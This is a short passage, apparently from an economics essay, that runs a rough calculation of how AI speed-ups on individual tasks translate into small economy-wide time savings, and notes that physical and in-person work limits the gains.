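A rough calculation shows how a large speed-up on individual tasks can become a small saving across the economy. GPT-5's 90-fold speed advantage saves 11% of working time after accounting for review and failed attempts. If this applies to the 20% of work that Acemoglu counted as exposed, and 22% of firms use AI for all of it, the economy saves 0.11 × 0.20 × 0.22, or about 0.5% of its working time. If the model succeeded 90% of the time and all firms used it for the same 20% of work, the saving would be about 12%, even if review took as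 long as before. Greater reliability and wider use could therefore have large effects even if AI could do no new kinds of task.

If AI helps with only 20% of the work, it can't save more than 20% of the time. Much of the rest is physical or has to be done with people in person. Language models can reduce a hospital's paperwork, but speeding up the lifting and washing of patients would take far more dependable robots than the ones that still failed most of the time when given a block of an unfamiliar colour.
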